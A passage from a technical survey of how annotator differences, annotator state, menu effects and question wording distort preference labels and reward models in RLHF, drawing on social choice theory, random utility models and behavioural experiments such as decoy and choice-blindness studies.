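Average reward is one possible target, and Shirali and colleagues give a reason to prefer it. Comparisons leave an undetermined constant in each type's rewards, just as they do for each prompt. Adding 10 to one type's rewards raises every response's average by the same amount, so the order doesn't change. But it could change which response is best for the worst-off type. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards avoid this problem, and equal weight for each person is the natural choice among those. They still regard the choice of weights as a social and policy question.

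### When annotators' own condition affects the labels

A user's purpose or type may stay fixed throughout a dataset, but an annotator's state can change during a shift. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply the pooled formula to these changing states. If the states' effects are independent across people and over time, and centre on a stable preference, they act like extra noise that averages out over many labels.

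A reward model may learn the wrong size for a score gap when it averages over hidden context. Suppose a response is better by 1 point on average, but changes in the rater's mood make the gap 3 points half the time and −1 the other half. The response wins 61% of comparisons overall, so the reward model learns the right order but a gap of only 0.45 points instead of 1.

State effects do not average out if some states are common and push judgments in the same direction. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 20% of labels come from annotators under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response. The overall share then rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, even if the annotators work independently. An even split becomes 53%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.12. With a penalty of β = 0.1 for leaving the reference model, even this small gap would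 multiply the favoured response's relative probability by 3.3.

Shared working conditions can also make annotators' judgments correlated. The correlation doesn't change the 3-point shift, but makes it harder to measure. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that annotators under sustained strain favour responses that offer immediate emotional acknowledgment and unconditional validation. Their paper includes a plan for an audit but no measurements. The numbers above are invented for illustration. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot responses.

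The most direct of its five predictions is that annotators prefer validating responses more strongly the more distressing content they have seen. Only companies with records of individual annotators could test this. The proposed pilot instead uses public models, comparing three training stages of one model on 200 prompts, some neutral and some about grief or loneliness. It would test whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable, but could not show that annotators' states caused any difference it found. Ordinary accuracy tests would also miss the problem, because the held-out labels usually come from the same annotators under the same conditions.

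### When the people who ask also judge

The pooled formula used the same weights w(s) for every prompt. But the weights vary between prompts when people judge answers to questions they wrote themselves, as with the medical experts whom Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe. In causal inference, a hidden factor like expertise is called a confounder because it affects both the treatment (here the prompt with its two responses) and the outcome (the label).

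As an invented illustration, suppose experts are 10% of users and choose technical answers 88% of the time, while everyone else chooses them 12% of the time. If experts write 80% of the questions about drug interactions, technical answers win 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 73% of those comparisons. If the developer had assigned the questions to users at random, technical answers would have won 20%.

A developer whose model will keep answering the same experts should want it to reflect their taste, so the 73% isn't necessarily a mistake. The figure becomes misleading when patients start asking the same questions. Random assignment removes the confounding, but the resulting 20% still averages over two groups who want different things.

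Recording the hidden factor helps only if the data contain enough of the relevant combinations of factor and request. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some annotators judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The first group mostly saw ordinary requests, and the second mostly saw attempts to elicit harmful behaviour. The labels therefore provide little evidence about how the first group would judge responses to harmful requests. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on data in which each group saw only one kind of request, the models predicted fewer than 55% of preferences correctly for the missing combinations, even though they received the objective as an input.

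### What identifiers and repeated judgments add

A second, independent label on the pair from each user would distinguish the two mole populations. A mixture of lawn-mole and skin-mole users would repeat their choices 86% of the time, while users who all preferred the gardening answer by 0.14 points would repeat theirs only 50% of the time.

Recovering the average value gap takes more repeats. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, start from the fact that, if a person chooses the first response with probability p, the value gap is the log-odds, which equals an infinite sum:

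log(p/(1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

Here p³ is the probability that the person chooses the first response three times in a row. Three labels per person can therefore estimate the first three terms but provide no direct estimate of the later ones. The error from leaving out the later terms shrinks exponentially as the number of labels per person grows. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of labels per person needed to rank models correctly grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two models. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate.

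For the mole users, the sum still favours the gardening answer after eleven terms and turns negative at the twelfth. An analyst who knew there were exactly two kinds of user would need only three labels from each user, because the three unknowns are the share of one kind and the two choice probabilities. Aiyer and Shao do not assume this, but they do assume a known noise level and a limit on the strength of preferences. One of their methods draws the number of repeats at random for each user and task. In simulations it needed 1 to 2.24 repeats on average, but many more in a few cases.

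Existing data seldom contain such repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, or fewer than three each on average. Repeats also have to be independent, because a user who remembers their first answer and gives it again adds no information about how strong their preference is.

Annotator identifiers are useful even when nobody judges the same pair twice, provided that people's tastes overlap. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward models, which learn a small set of scoring functions from everyone's labels, along with a few weights for each person. A new annotator therefore needs to provide only a few comparisons.

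Another option is to have someone of every type label every pair. Suppose two equally common types have value gaps of 2 and −4. Both choose the first response with probability 0.016 and both choose the second with probability 0.117. The log of the ratio is −2, the sum of the two gaps, so the unanimous pairs reveal the average. Shirali and colleagues prove that if the developer trains the language model directly on the labels and there are more than three types, any loss function of the kind they study must discard every split vote to be sure of finding the best policy. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores uses all the labels but costs more.

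None of this makes different people's scores comparable, because noise can differ between people as well as between prompts. If the choices of users with a skin mole are half as noisy as other users' choices, their gap of 4 is equivalent to a gap of only 2 on the others' scale, and the average then favours the gardening answer.

An annotator's identifier stays the same when the annotator gets tired. A developer would also need to know when each label was made and what the annotator had been doing beforehand to separate that person's states. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that developers with identifiers and timestamps look for preferences that drift within a session, or that shift across many annotators at once when working conditions change.

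## Theorems on menus: what choices between two options say about larger sets

A label can depend on the other responses on the menu, as well as on the annotator's identity and condition. Reward models learn mostly from choices between two responses, but developers use them to choose among many. This requires an assumption about how people's choices change as the menu grows.

### Luce's assumption and the two buses

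The usual assumption is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), in the form that the psychologist Duncan Luce gave it in 1959. Under IIA, for any two options x and y, the ratio

P(x chosen from M) / P(y chosen from M)

is the same for every menu M that contains both. If no probability is zero, each option must then have a score r such that

P(y chosen from M) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(z)),

where the sum runs over everything on the menu. With two options this is the Bradley-Terry formula, so under IIA the pairs settle everything. If people choose A over B by 2 to 1 and B over C by 2 to 1, they must choose A over C by 4 to 1, and their choices from all three must split 4 : 2 : 1.

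The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that near-duplicates break this rule. The usual example involves buses. Half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and then the bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Under IIA, the ratio of drivers to red-bus passengers must stay at 1 to 1. The two buses are equally popular, so each option gets a third of commuters, and fewer people drive than before. More plausibly, half still drive and each bus gets a quarter, which changes the ratio to 2 to 1.

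In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) make the same point about text. Adding "feline" to a menu of "dog" and "cat" shouldn't make anyone less likely to pick "dog". Almost any response can be reworded without changing its value to the reader, so they conclude that human preferences for text do not satisfy IIA.

### Same pairs, different choices from three

Without IIA, people's choices between two options do not determine what they choose from larger menus. Suppose a user asks for a curry recipe and the options are mild (a), medium (b) and hot (c). In one population, all six possible rankings are equally common. In another, half the people rank them a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a.

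| | All six rankings | Only abc and cba |
|---|---|---|
| Share preferring a to b | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share preferring b to c | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share preferring a to c | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share choosing b from all three | 1/3 | 0 |

A reward model would give the three recipes equal scores for both populations, and Luce's formula would predict that each gets a third of the choices. This prediction is right for the first population but wrong for the second, where medium is nobody's favourite.

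Uneven pairwise splits can also leave the favourites undetermined. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two populations in which two-thirds of people prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer a to c. In one, the rankings abc, bac and cab are equally common, so each option is the favourite of a third of people. In the other, two-thirds of people rank the options abc and the rest rank them cba, so a is the favourite of two-thirds, c of one-third, and b of no one.

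Economists study such populations with random utility theory, which Henry Block and Jacob Marschak developed around 1960. It assumes that each choice goes to the top option in some ranking, and that the ranking varies at random between people or occasions. Hidden context fits this description, since a user's unrecorded purpose determines which ranking applies. Block and Marschak found a condition that choice probabilities must satisfy if they come from random rankings. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that the condition is also sufficient, as *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) recounts. In the notation of *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024), it requires that for every menu A and every option y on it,

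Σ (−1)^(number of options in B but not in A) · P(y chosen from B) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all menus B that contain A.

For option b on the menu {a, b} in the three-recipe example, the sum is the share choosing b from that pair minus the share choosing b from all three. This difference is the share of people who rank the options c, b, a, because they choose b over a but switch to c when it is available. That share can't be negative, so adding an option can never make b more popular. The difference is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 in the first population and 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 in the second, which are the correct shares for cba. With three options, choices from the pairs and the triple are enough to determine how common every ranking is.

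With four options, even choices from every possible menu may not be enough to identify the distribution of preferences. A population split evenly between the rankings abcd and badc has the same choice frequencies on every menu as one split evenly between abdc and bacd. In both populations, a and b each get half the choices when both are on the menu, and if only one of them is there, it gets all the choices. When only c and d are available, they also split the choices evenly. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) notes that the distribution of preferences generally can't be recovered from choices, but that it can be when the options are lotteries and everyone maximises expected utility.

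Falmagne's test requires choices from every menu. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found a version for incomplete data, which *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) describes as involving infinitely many inequalities in general. For data from pairs alone, a manageable list of conditions seems unattainable, according to *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022), because a closely related problem is computationally intractable. One simple necessary condition is that the shares of people for whom "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" hold cannot add up to more than 2, because any ranking satisfies at most two of these statements. In the earlier circle, each statement held for 73% of people, so the shares add up to 2.19 and no mixture of consistent rankings could produce them. A mixture could produce a circle of 60% majorities.

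These gaps matter because current training methods, including GRPO, routinely use many candidates for each prompt. *IRPM* (2026) describes a common practice of comparing the candidates in pairs and converting the results into a reward for each. If the aim is to produce what people would choose from the whole set, pairwise comparisons give only limits on those choices. People whose favourite is b prefer it to every rival, so their share cannot exceed the smallest share that prefers b to any single rival. Kim and colleagues build a training method on these limits, producing each response in proportion to its upper limit. They also prove that with M responses, no method that uses only pairs can guarantee every group of people with the same favourite more than 2/M of its proportional share of the output, which is a fifth when there are ten responses.

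### When the menu changes what people want

Everyone in these populations has a ranking that stays the same whatever is on offer. The economist Amartya Sen gave examples of sensible people whose rankings change with the options. A dinner guest takes an apple when two are left in the basket but takes nothing when only one is left, because it would be rude to take the last one. Someone else would rather have tea with an acquaintance than go home, but goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, having learned something about the acquaintance from the offer.

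Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can decide whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as their objectives or norms.

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or either apple on its own | Nothing |
| Nothing, or one of two apples | An apple |
| Tea or home | Tea |
| Home or cocaine | Home |
| Tea or cocaine | Tea |
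| Tea, home or cocaine | Home |

Neither case can be detected from pairwise choices alone. The guest's pairwise choices fit a ranking with "nothing" at the top and the two apples tied below it. The visitor's fit a ranking with tea first, then home, then cocaine. A reward model trained on these pairs would fit them perfectly but predict the wrong choice from the larger menu.

Some philosophers reply that the options need fuller descriptions. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different acts, and the guest can rank them consistently. This resembles Savage's reply about Mr Smith's $100 and has a similar problem, because the two acts never appear on the same menu and so no choice compares them directly. A standard reward model also couldn't use the fuller descriptions, since the score r(x, y) depends on the prompt and the response but not on the alternatives.

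Menu dependence shows up in pairwise choices when one option gives the labeler information about the other. Suppose response A is polished but contains a factual error, response B is plain and correct but doesn't mention the disputed fact, and response C is badly written but gives the fact correctly. A labeler who doesn't know the subject prefers A to B and B to C because of the writing. When A and C appear together, C exposes the error, so the labeler prefers C. These three preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can fit them all.

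### The pair as a menu

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, by Wenqian Xing, offers a model of how the pairing itself affects the label. For responses i and j with values v_i and v_j,

log-odds of choosing i over j = η_ij + β_ij · (v_i − v_j).

The default η_ij covers influences unrelated to value, such as a habit of picking the first response or a liking for a familiar format. The attention multiplier β_ij is zero or more, and is small when the relevant difference is hard to see. It works like the prompt scale but can vary between pairs within a prompt. The idea comes from the economics of rational inattention, in which people weigh the effort of examining the evidence against the benefit of choosing well.

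As with the prompt scale, labels can therefore split almost evenly even when the gap is large, such as when one response has a serious flaw that labelers rarely notice. Low attention also makes labels much less informative, even if the developer knows how low it is. Xing derives a lower limit on the number of labels needed to tell which response is better. With no default, a 5% error rate and equally large gaps in either direction, the limit rises from 4 labels when attention times the gap is 1 to 325 when it is 0.1.

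Scores that reproduce the log-odds exactly exist only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. One half of the proof is simple cancellation:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

For the other half, give one response a score of zero and score every other response by adding up the log-odds along any chain of comparisons that leads to it. If every cycle sums to zero, all chains to the same response give the same total, so the scores are well defined. Cycles still sum to zero when attention is equal everywhere, because equal attention only rescales the values, but they generally don't when attention is unequal. Xing finds more cyclic structure in Chatbot Arena votes than sampling noise would explain, though pooling different voters and prompts could also produce that structure.

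Comparisons can pass the test even if the scores don't measure value. Suppose each response has a fixed amount of superficial appeal, and the default for a pair is the difference in appeal. These defaults sum to zero around every cycle, as score differences do, so the comparisons still pass. If A is better than B by 1 point, attention is 0.5, and B's format gives it an advantage of 1, the log-odds of choosing A are 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5. The reward model will rank B above A, and the error can't be detected from the comparisons.

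If the log-odds fail the test, training still settles on the closest-fitting scores, as we saw. When the log-odds are small, Xing shows that these scores are approximately a projection: they minimise the squared differences between the observed log-odds and the score gaps, weighted by how often each pair appears. It can produce the reversal mentioned earlier, where every majority is right but the fit puts two responses in the wrong order. Let A, B and C have values 2, 1 and 0, with no defaults. B and C have the same layout, so their difference stands out, while A's different layout makes it harder to compare with either. For some small number e, this might give:

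| Pair | Value gap | Attention | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | e | e |
| A over C | 2 | e/2 | e |
| B over C | 1 | 5e | 5e |

The better response wins a majority in every pair. But going round from A to B to C and back to A gives e + 5e − e = 5e, which isn't zero. To find the fit, set C's score to 0 and call the others a and b. If each pair appears equally often, the fit minimises

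(a − b − e)² + (a − e)² + (b − 5e)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2e and 2b − a = 4e, so a = 8e/3 and b = 10e/3. The worse response, B, ranks first because of its large margin over C. The reversal also occurs with larger log-odds. With e = 0.4, the majorities are 60%, 60% and 88%, and the exact fit still ranks B first.

One might hope that a better model could separate value from attention and defaults. Xing proves in one line that comparisons alone do not allow it. Write ℓ_ij for the observed log-odds, choose any values v and any attention multipliers β, and set the defaults to

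η_ij = ℓ_ij − β_ij · (v_i − v_j).

Substituting these defaults into the model gives exactly ℓ_ij for every pair, so any values, including the true ones in reverse order, fit the data perfectly.

Ruling out defaults helps recover only the order of the values. In the example, values of 100, 1 and 0 with attention of e/99, e/100 and 5e fit as well as values of 2, 1 and 0. In general, any values whose order agrees with the majorities will fit if attention is β_ij = ℓ_ij / (v_i − v_j). Values trade off against attention much as utilities trade off against probabilities for Ana and Ben, and more labels don't remove the trade-off. A developer would need to restrict attention and defaults in advance, or measure them separately.

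### When the training menus have more than two options

Developers sometimes ask people to choose from longer lists, which provides information about larger menus, but a model trained on these choices may still assume IIA. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), for example, derives a training objective for such choices from the multinomial logit model, another name for Luce's formula, which implies IIA.

Xu and colleagues show that fitting Luce's formula to choices from larger menus can rank the minority's preferred response above the majority's. Suppose 60% of people like one kind of response, 40% like another, and everyone is indifferent between responses of the same kind. If a menu has two responses of the majority's kind and one of the minority's, the choices split 30%, 30% and 40%. To fit these shares, Luce's formula must score the minority's response higher by log(4/3), or about 0.29. With one response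 of each kind, the choices split 60 to 40, and the fit scores the majority's response higher.

In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the starting language model produced the majority's preferred kind of response 80% of the time. When people chose from pairs, training moved the model towards that kind. When they chose from larger menus, the model ended up producing the minority's kind almost exclusively. Xu and colleagues prove that, given enough data, this happens whenever the majority's share of the people is smaller than its kind's average share of the menus that contain both kinds. In such pairs, its kind's share is always half, which is less than any majority's share of the people. In the simulated menus of four, it is about 66%, which is more than the majority's 60% share of the people. A starting model that is already good at producing what most people want makes the failure more likely,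 because the majority's choices are divided among more good responses.

Xu and colleagues also tested a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The prompt was a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators, instructed to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases when it was trained on pairs, but in less than 50%, which is worse than guessing, when it was trained on menus with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. The test used a single prompt and simulated annotators, though they say other prompts gave similar results. The failure is also predictable, because three similar answers that share 70% of the choices get about 23% each, less than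 the short answer's 30%.

Xu and colleagues suggest splitting each choice into pairs, but warn that this may have other flaws. The result depends on how the pairs are made. If annotators name only their favourite, and the developer records it as beating the other three, each choice of the short answer adds three wins over informative answers, while each choice of an informative answer adds only one win over the short one. The short answer wins 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56% of the comparisons between the two kinds. If annotators rank all four, as InstructGPT's labelers did, it wins the correct 30%.

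Duplicates can distort what a model produces even when all the data come from pairs. Some methods use the language model's own probability of a response as its score. If 60% of people prefer one kind of response over another, each response of the preferred kind must be 1.5 times as likely as each response of the other kind. If there are 10 ways to write the preferred kind and 100 ways to write the other, the model produces the preferred kind only 15 / (15 + 100) = 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, because they can be phrased in many more ways.

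### How the choice of responses changes the winner

Standard reward-model training on pairs avoids that problem, but a third response can still determine which of two others gets the higher score. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) simulated five voters ranking three colours. Two ranked them red, green, blue, and three ranked them blue, red, green. The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 comparisons drawn from these voters.

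When the comparisons involved only red and blue, the trained model almost always answered "blue", which three of the five voters preferred. When the comparisons also included green, it almost always answered "red", although no voter had changed their mind about red and blue. This happened because reward models rank options by their average share of wins, and all five voters prefer red to green, while only three prefer blue to green. Over all the pairs, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2.

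Maura-Rivero and colleagues call this a violation of IIA, by which they mean the economist Kenneth Arrow's condition on voting rules. It requires a group's choice between two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. Luce's condition is about what people choose from different menus, not how a procedure combines their preferences. The reversal comes from the training, not from any change in the simulated voters' tastes that would violate Luce's condition.

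Reversals may be less common in practice. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Jiancong Xiao and co-authors that RLHF respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The colour simulation has hundreds of labels for each of its three pairs, whereas most items in real preference data are unique. The simulation's answer is still a problem because it depends on whether someone happened to include green, though red is not obviously wrong, since it is nobody's last choice.

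The fitted scores also depend on how often each response appears in comparisons, as in the earlier examples with two types of user. In Xing's example, B scored 2e/3 higher than A when all three pairs were equally common. If A were compared with B four times as often as either was compared with C, the same calculation would put A above B by 4e/9. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes two responses that people choose equally often. If one appears in most of the comparisons and the other in few, the fitted score may be wrong only for the rarer one. Frequency would not have these effects if Bradley-Terry were exactly true, because the correct scores would then fit every pair however often it appeared.

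Developers also change the mix of pairs as they train. In the iterative form of RLHF analysed in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026), one response in each pair comes from the model in training and the other from a fixed reference model. The comparisons change as the model trains, so the best-fitting scores can change even if nobody's preferences do. Rawat makes the general point in terms of social choice, treating the sampling scheme as part of the aggregation rule that pooled scores reflect.

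### Modelling preferences without scores

One option is to use a general preference model, which predicts how likely people are to prefer response x to response y without requiring each response to have a score. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, write this probability as σ(U(x, y)), where U can be any function of x and y. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which U is a difference of scores. Without that restriction, a model can represent circular preferences, in which people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

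With no scores to maximise, training needs another goal, such as finding an unbeaten policy, as Nash learning does. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for leaving the reference model, this amounts to a voting rule called maximal lotteries. If one option beats every other by a majority, the rule always picks it, and otherwise it may randomise. In their simulations, a method of this kind answered "blue" whether or not green was included. When three voters' preferences formed a circle, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrarily. The rule would also choose A in Xing's example, since A wins both its comparisons.

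Adding the usual penalty makes the result depend partly on the sampled responses again. Koriyama and Liang study the case where U is close to a difference of scores. The first step of a natural Nash learning algorithm then nearly matches RLHF, with each response's reward equal to its average U against responses from the reference model. If the reference model produces Xing's three responses equally often, these averages are 2e/3 for A, 4e/3 for B and −2e for C. B scores highest, and the gaps are the same as in the Bradley-Terry fit. The circular part of the preferences starts to affect the algorithm at the second step. They also question whether guarding against the worst possible rival is the right aim, and propose repeatedly replacing a response with one that people tend to prefer to it.

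A general preference model can match every pairwise probability without determining what people would choose from three options. Kim and colleagues' two populations have identical pairwise probabilities, so they lead to the same model and the same policy. Without a penalty, Nash learning would always produce option *a*, the favourite of two-thirds of people in one population and one-third in the other. It also ignores the size of a majority, so on the mole question it would always give the gardening answer, which 53.6% of users choose, even though the dermatologist answer is worth more on average.

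Dropping the scores also doesn't correct for attention or defaults. As Xing points out, a general preference model may estimate the observed probabilities accurately without identifying the differences in value behind them. If 55% of labelers miss an error in the longer of two answers and so pick it out of habit, the model will correctly predict the 55%, and Nash learning will favour the answer with the error.

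## Experiments on people: how state, menu and question form change preferences

If every choice comes from a fixed mixture of rankings, adding an option to a menu can never make another option more popular. Huber, Payne and Puto showed in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982) that people break this rule. They asked 153 business students to choose within each of six categories (cars, restaurants, beers, film, lotteries and television sets), with each option described by two attributes.

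Suppose a shopper is choosing between two six-packs of beer. The first costs 80 cents less, and the second scores 20 points higher for quality. The shop then adds a third beer, a decoy, which costs at least as much as the first but less than the second, and scores 10 points lower than the first. Hardly anyone picks the decoy, but its presence makes people more likely to pick the first beer. Researchers call this the attraction effect.

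The size of the decoy effect depended on how Huber and colleagues measured it. When different students saw different menus, 44% chose one of the cars from a pair, and 66% chose it when the menu also included a certain kind of decoy. But when 93 students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the average share of the options that the decoys had favoured fell only 3 points, from 56% to 53%. Many students may have repeated their earlier answers. Even so, they switched between the two main options about a fifth of the time, and 37% of those switches were in the opposite direction to the decoy effect, so much of the change had nothing to do with the menu.

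Decoys are also a problem for scores fitted to pairwise choices. Suppose people split evenly between the two original beers, and 80% prefer the second to the decoy. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the two original beers equal scores and predicts that 80% will also prefer the first to the decoy. But everyone should prefer the first, because the decoy has no advantage over it. As Huber and colleagues point out, unanimity requires an infinite gap between scores, which is inconsistent with finite gaps between the other pairs.

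One possible explanation is that people compare the options in pairs and pick the one with the most wins. The first beer easily beats the decoy, so adding the decoy gives it an extra win. Reward models also rank responses by their share of wins, as in the earlier colour simulation.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, suggests instead that people who are unsure what they want look for a choice they can justify. "It is clearly better than that one" is a good reason whatever one's tastes. Simonson also used this idea to predict a second effect, that an option gains share when it becomes the compromise, because a compromise is easier to defend. For example, if a restaurant that serves a mild and a medium curry adds a hot one, the medium should gain share, even though the hot curry competes more closely with it than with the mild. In Simonson's experiments, options did tend to gain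 share when they became the middle choice. Both this compromise effect and the attraction effect were stronger among people who expected to justify their decisions to others. Annotators whose employers review their work may expect the same.

### Does the attraction effect survive outside the laboratory?

The attraction effect may depend a lot on how experimenters describe the options. According to Simonson, Ratneshwar and colleagues objected early on that the attribute values in the original experiments meant little to participants. When they explained the values more fully, the effect became weaker but did not disappear. Other researchers then found it in choices between gambles played for real money, where the numbers are easy to understand. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, traced much of the variation in its strength to seven factors, including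 how meaningful the information was and how much people knew about the product.

The dispute resumed in 2014, when Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that the decoy effect mostly disappeared if people saw or tasted the options instead of reading a number for each attribute. The decoy's position also matters. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, a 2024 paper on AI models, cites human studies in which poorly placed decoys had little effect or even reversed the usual one.

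Chatbot responses don't come with a price and a quality score, so the 22-point jump for the car is a poor guide to how a third response would affect preference labels. A labeler has to read every response and may not notice that one is worse than another in every way. Huber and colleagues expected a weaker effect even when people had to check two numbers instead of one to see that the decoy was inferior. The most likely decoy in preference data is a near-copy of another response, but with an obvious mistake added. Sampling several responses from the same model can easily produce one.

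### Choosing, pricing and rating

A preference can also reverse when only the question changes. In experiments published by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1971, people often chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites such reversals as evidence that people often construct a preference when asked, instead of recalling one they already have.

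Which option people value more can also depend on whether they see the options together or separately. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two second-hand dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the first or $20 for the second. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the first and $27 for the second. It is hard to tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another dictionary for comparison, but a torn cover is obviously a defect.

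This matters for reward models because labelers usually see two responses side by side, while a chatbot's user usually sees one. A label may therefore reflect a difference the user would never notice.

In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), annotators rated individual responses from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Separately, they picked the better response in each pair or called the two equal. Across 500 pairs, the ratings and the direct comparisons agreed only 40.6% of the time.

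Most of the disagreements were mild, with a tie under one method and a winner under the other. The two methods picked opposite winners for 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both picked a winner. Ordinary disagreement between annotators must explain part of this. In a related check, one annotator's comparisons matched the majority view of three others only 62.7% of the time, even counting a tie on just one side as half a match. The responses in the inconsistent pairs also tended to be closer in quality.

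The evaluation method affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to select the best of 64 responses. People then judged the selected responses against those of a reference model, either by comparing them directly or by rating each response separately. In direct comparisons, selection with the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points, while selection with the ratings-trained one raised it by 5.3. With separate ratings, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively.

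### Teaching people how to answer

If the form of a question affects the answer, developers might choose the form that suits their algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), using a delivery game instead of text. They taught participants how the game awards points, so that everyone started with the same values, then asked them to compare short clips of a vehicle's route.

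Suppose each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. The vehicle starts 10 moves from the goal. In the first clip, it makes four moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −2. In the second, it makes four moves straight towards the goal, for a total of −4. Someone who judges by partial return, meaning the points earned in the clip, prefers the first. Someone who judges by regret, meaning how far the decisions fall short of the best possible ones, prefers the second, because the detour in the first adds eight moves to the journey for only two coins, a net loss of 6 points. Both people want the same thing, but an algorithm that assumes the wrong rule will misinterpret their labels.

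Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards one rule or the other:

| What they changed | People in each group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Trained people to use the rule | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Trained people in one game, then tested them in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
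| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

Displaying the figures is only a proof of concept, since a developer who already knew the true rewards wouldn't need the labels. Changing the question is much easier in practice. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on agreement with regret.

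A question's wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked 10 people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to direct attention to both the points earned and the vehicle's prospects at the end of the clip. The question did not significantly shift people's preferences towards a rule based on both, but it did significantly shift them towards the regret rule.

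In most of the experiments, labels from people who had been steered towards a rule produced better reward functions when the algorithm assumed the same rule. Training people to use partial return in the original game was an exception. Their labels fitted the rule better, but the learned rewards were comparatively poor, which the researchers attribute to an identification problem with partial return.

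The p-values should be read with some caution because the tests compare individual judgments and most groups had only nine or ten people. Still, participants had learned the same scoring system and gave different answers to different questions about it. For labels on text, this suggests that "Which response is better?" and "Which response would help the user most?" might need different models of choice, though the experiments did not test such questions.

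There is less evidence on the effects of wording in chatbot data. In a small survey, Ghafouri and colleagues slightly reworded prompts that people rated, and about 13% of participants gave inconsistent scores to versions with the same meaning. They did not design the survey as a controlled experiment.

### Swapping the response that someone chose

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators would notice if someone switched their choice. The method comes from a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. Psychologists call this failure "choice blindness".

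Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online research platform. Each of them compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public preference dataset. After some choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", with a request for a justification. On four of the 20 trials, this was the response the participant had rejected. The page left out the other response and the original label (A or B) of the one shown.

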